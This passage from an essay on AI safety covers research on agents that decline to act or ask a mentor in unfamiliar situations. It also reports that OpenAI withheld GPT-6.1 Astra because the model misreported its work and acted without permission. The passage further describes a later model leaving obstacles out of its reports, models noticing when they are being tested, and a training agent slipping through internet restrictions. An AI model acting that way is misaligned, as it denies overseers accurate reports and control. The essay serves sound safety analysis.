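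Plaut and a co-author, Liaw, have a second result for agents without a mentor. It assumes that the agent can always decline to act, which earns nothing but is safe. It also assumes that although acting in an unfamiliar situation may be disastrous, the reward can't drop suddenly as situations become less familiar. Suppose acting in a fully familiar situation earns 1, and the reward falls by at most 0.5 for each unit of distance from it. Acting is then no worse than declining up to a distance of 2, so the agent can explore cautiously outward from familiar situations. Yudkowsky's scenario breaks the second assumption, because a slightly more capable system might suddenly be able to overpower its developers in circumstances that look almost the same as before. Doing nothing may also be unsafe. For example, an operator who stops acting halfway through a reactor emergency can make it worse.

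Recognizing an unfamiliar situation is hard in practice. When researchers let the CoinRun agent hand control to a mentor, several sophisticated methods for detecting unusual inputs did no better than asking at random. One of the two best methods gave the agent a fixed chance of asking at every moment. An agent stuck at the wall would eventually ask, but this works only because waiting there does no harm.

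Plaut and colleagues ran 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks and told them to quit whenever they couldn't rule out harmful consequences or needed more information. With this instruction, the average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the average helpfulness score, on the same scale, fell by only 0.03. The trial didn't test a prompt that just told the models to be careful, so the improvement may have come more from the reminder about safety than from the option to quit.

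A system with bad motives might also recognize an unfamiliar situation and choose not to ask. Plaut agrees, and intends the method to train systems to be cautious rather than to catch those that aren't.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was a small step from OpenAI's previous model, GPT-6 Astra. The company planned to release it in October 2026 for use in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The new model was better at finishing difficult tasks without help. But on September 28, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the company would not release it. She said it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to go ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

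The decision shows that developers can find some problems in a more capable model before releasing it, and that good conduct in one model doesn't automatically carry over to the next, even when the two are only weeks apart. That isn't enough to establish Yudkowsky's claim about skill and alignment. Jain told the Wall Street Journal, in an article that Mint republished, that there is a trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and stopping it from giving up too easily, and GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on the second. OpenAI may simply have got the balance wrong.

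It corrected much of this within two months. GPT-6.2 Astra launched in November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to OpenAI's summary, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time, so that equal scores may mean worse behaviour.

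We can catch a model that fails its tests without knowing how many dangerous models would pass. In the simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so awareness in the written reasoning doesn't explain the improvement, though awareness the models didn't write down still could.

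Deciding whether to release a model also comes too late to prevent accidents during training. Mint reports that many of OpenAI's known security incidents involved models it never planned to release. A week before the GPT-6.1 announcement, the company said it had paused training on its most capable models because an agent had used a gap in its internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes, which was soon enough for this agent but might not be for the kind of system Yudkowsky has in mind.

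OpenAI has since resumed training with internet access cut off, according to Bloomberg. This makes training safer, but the model gets less practice working online, which it will do once customers have it.
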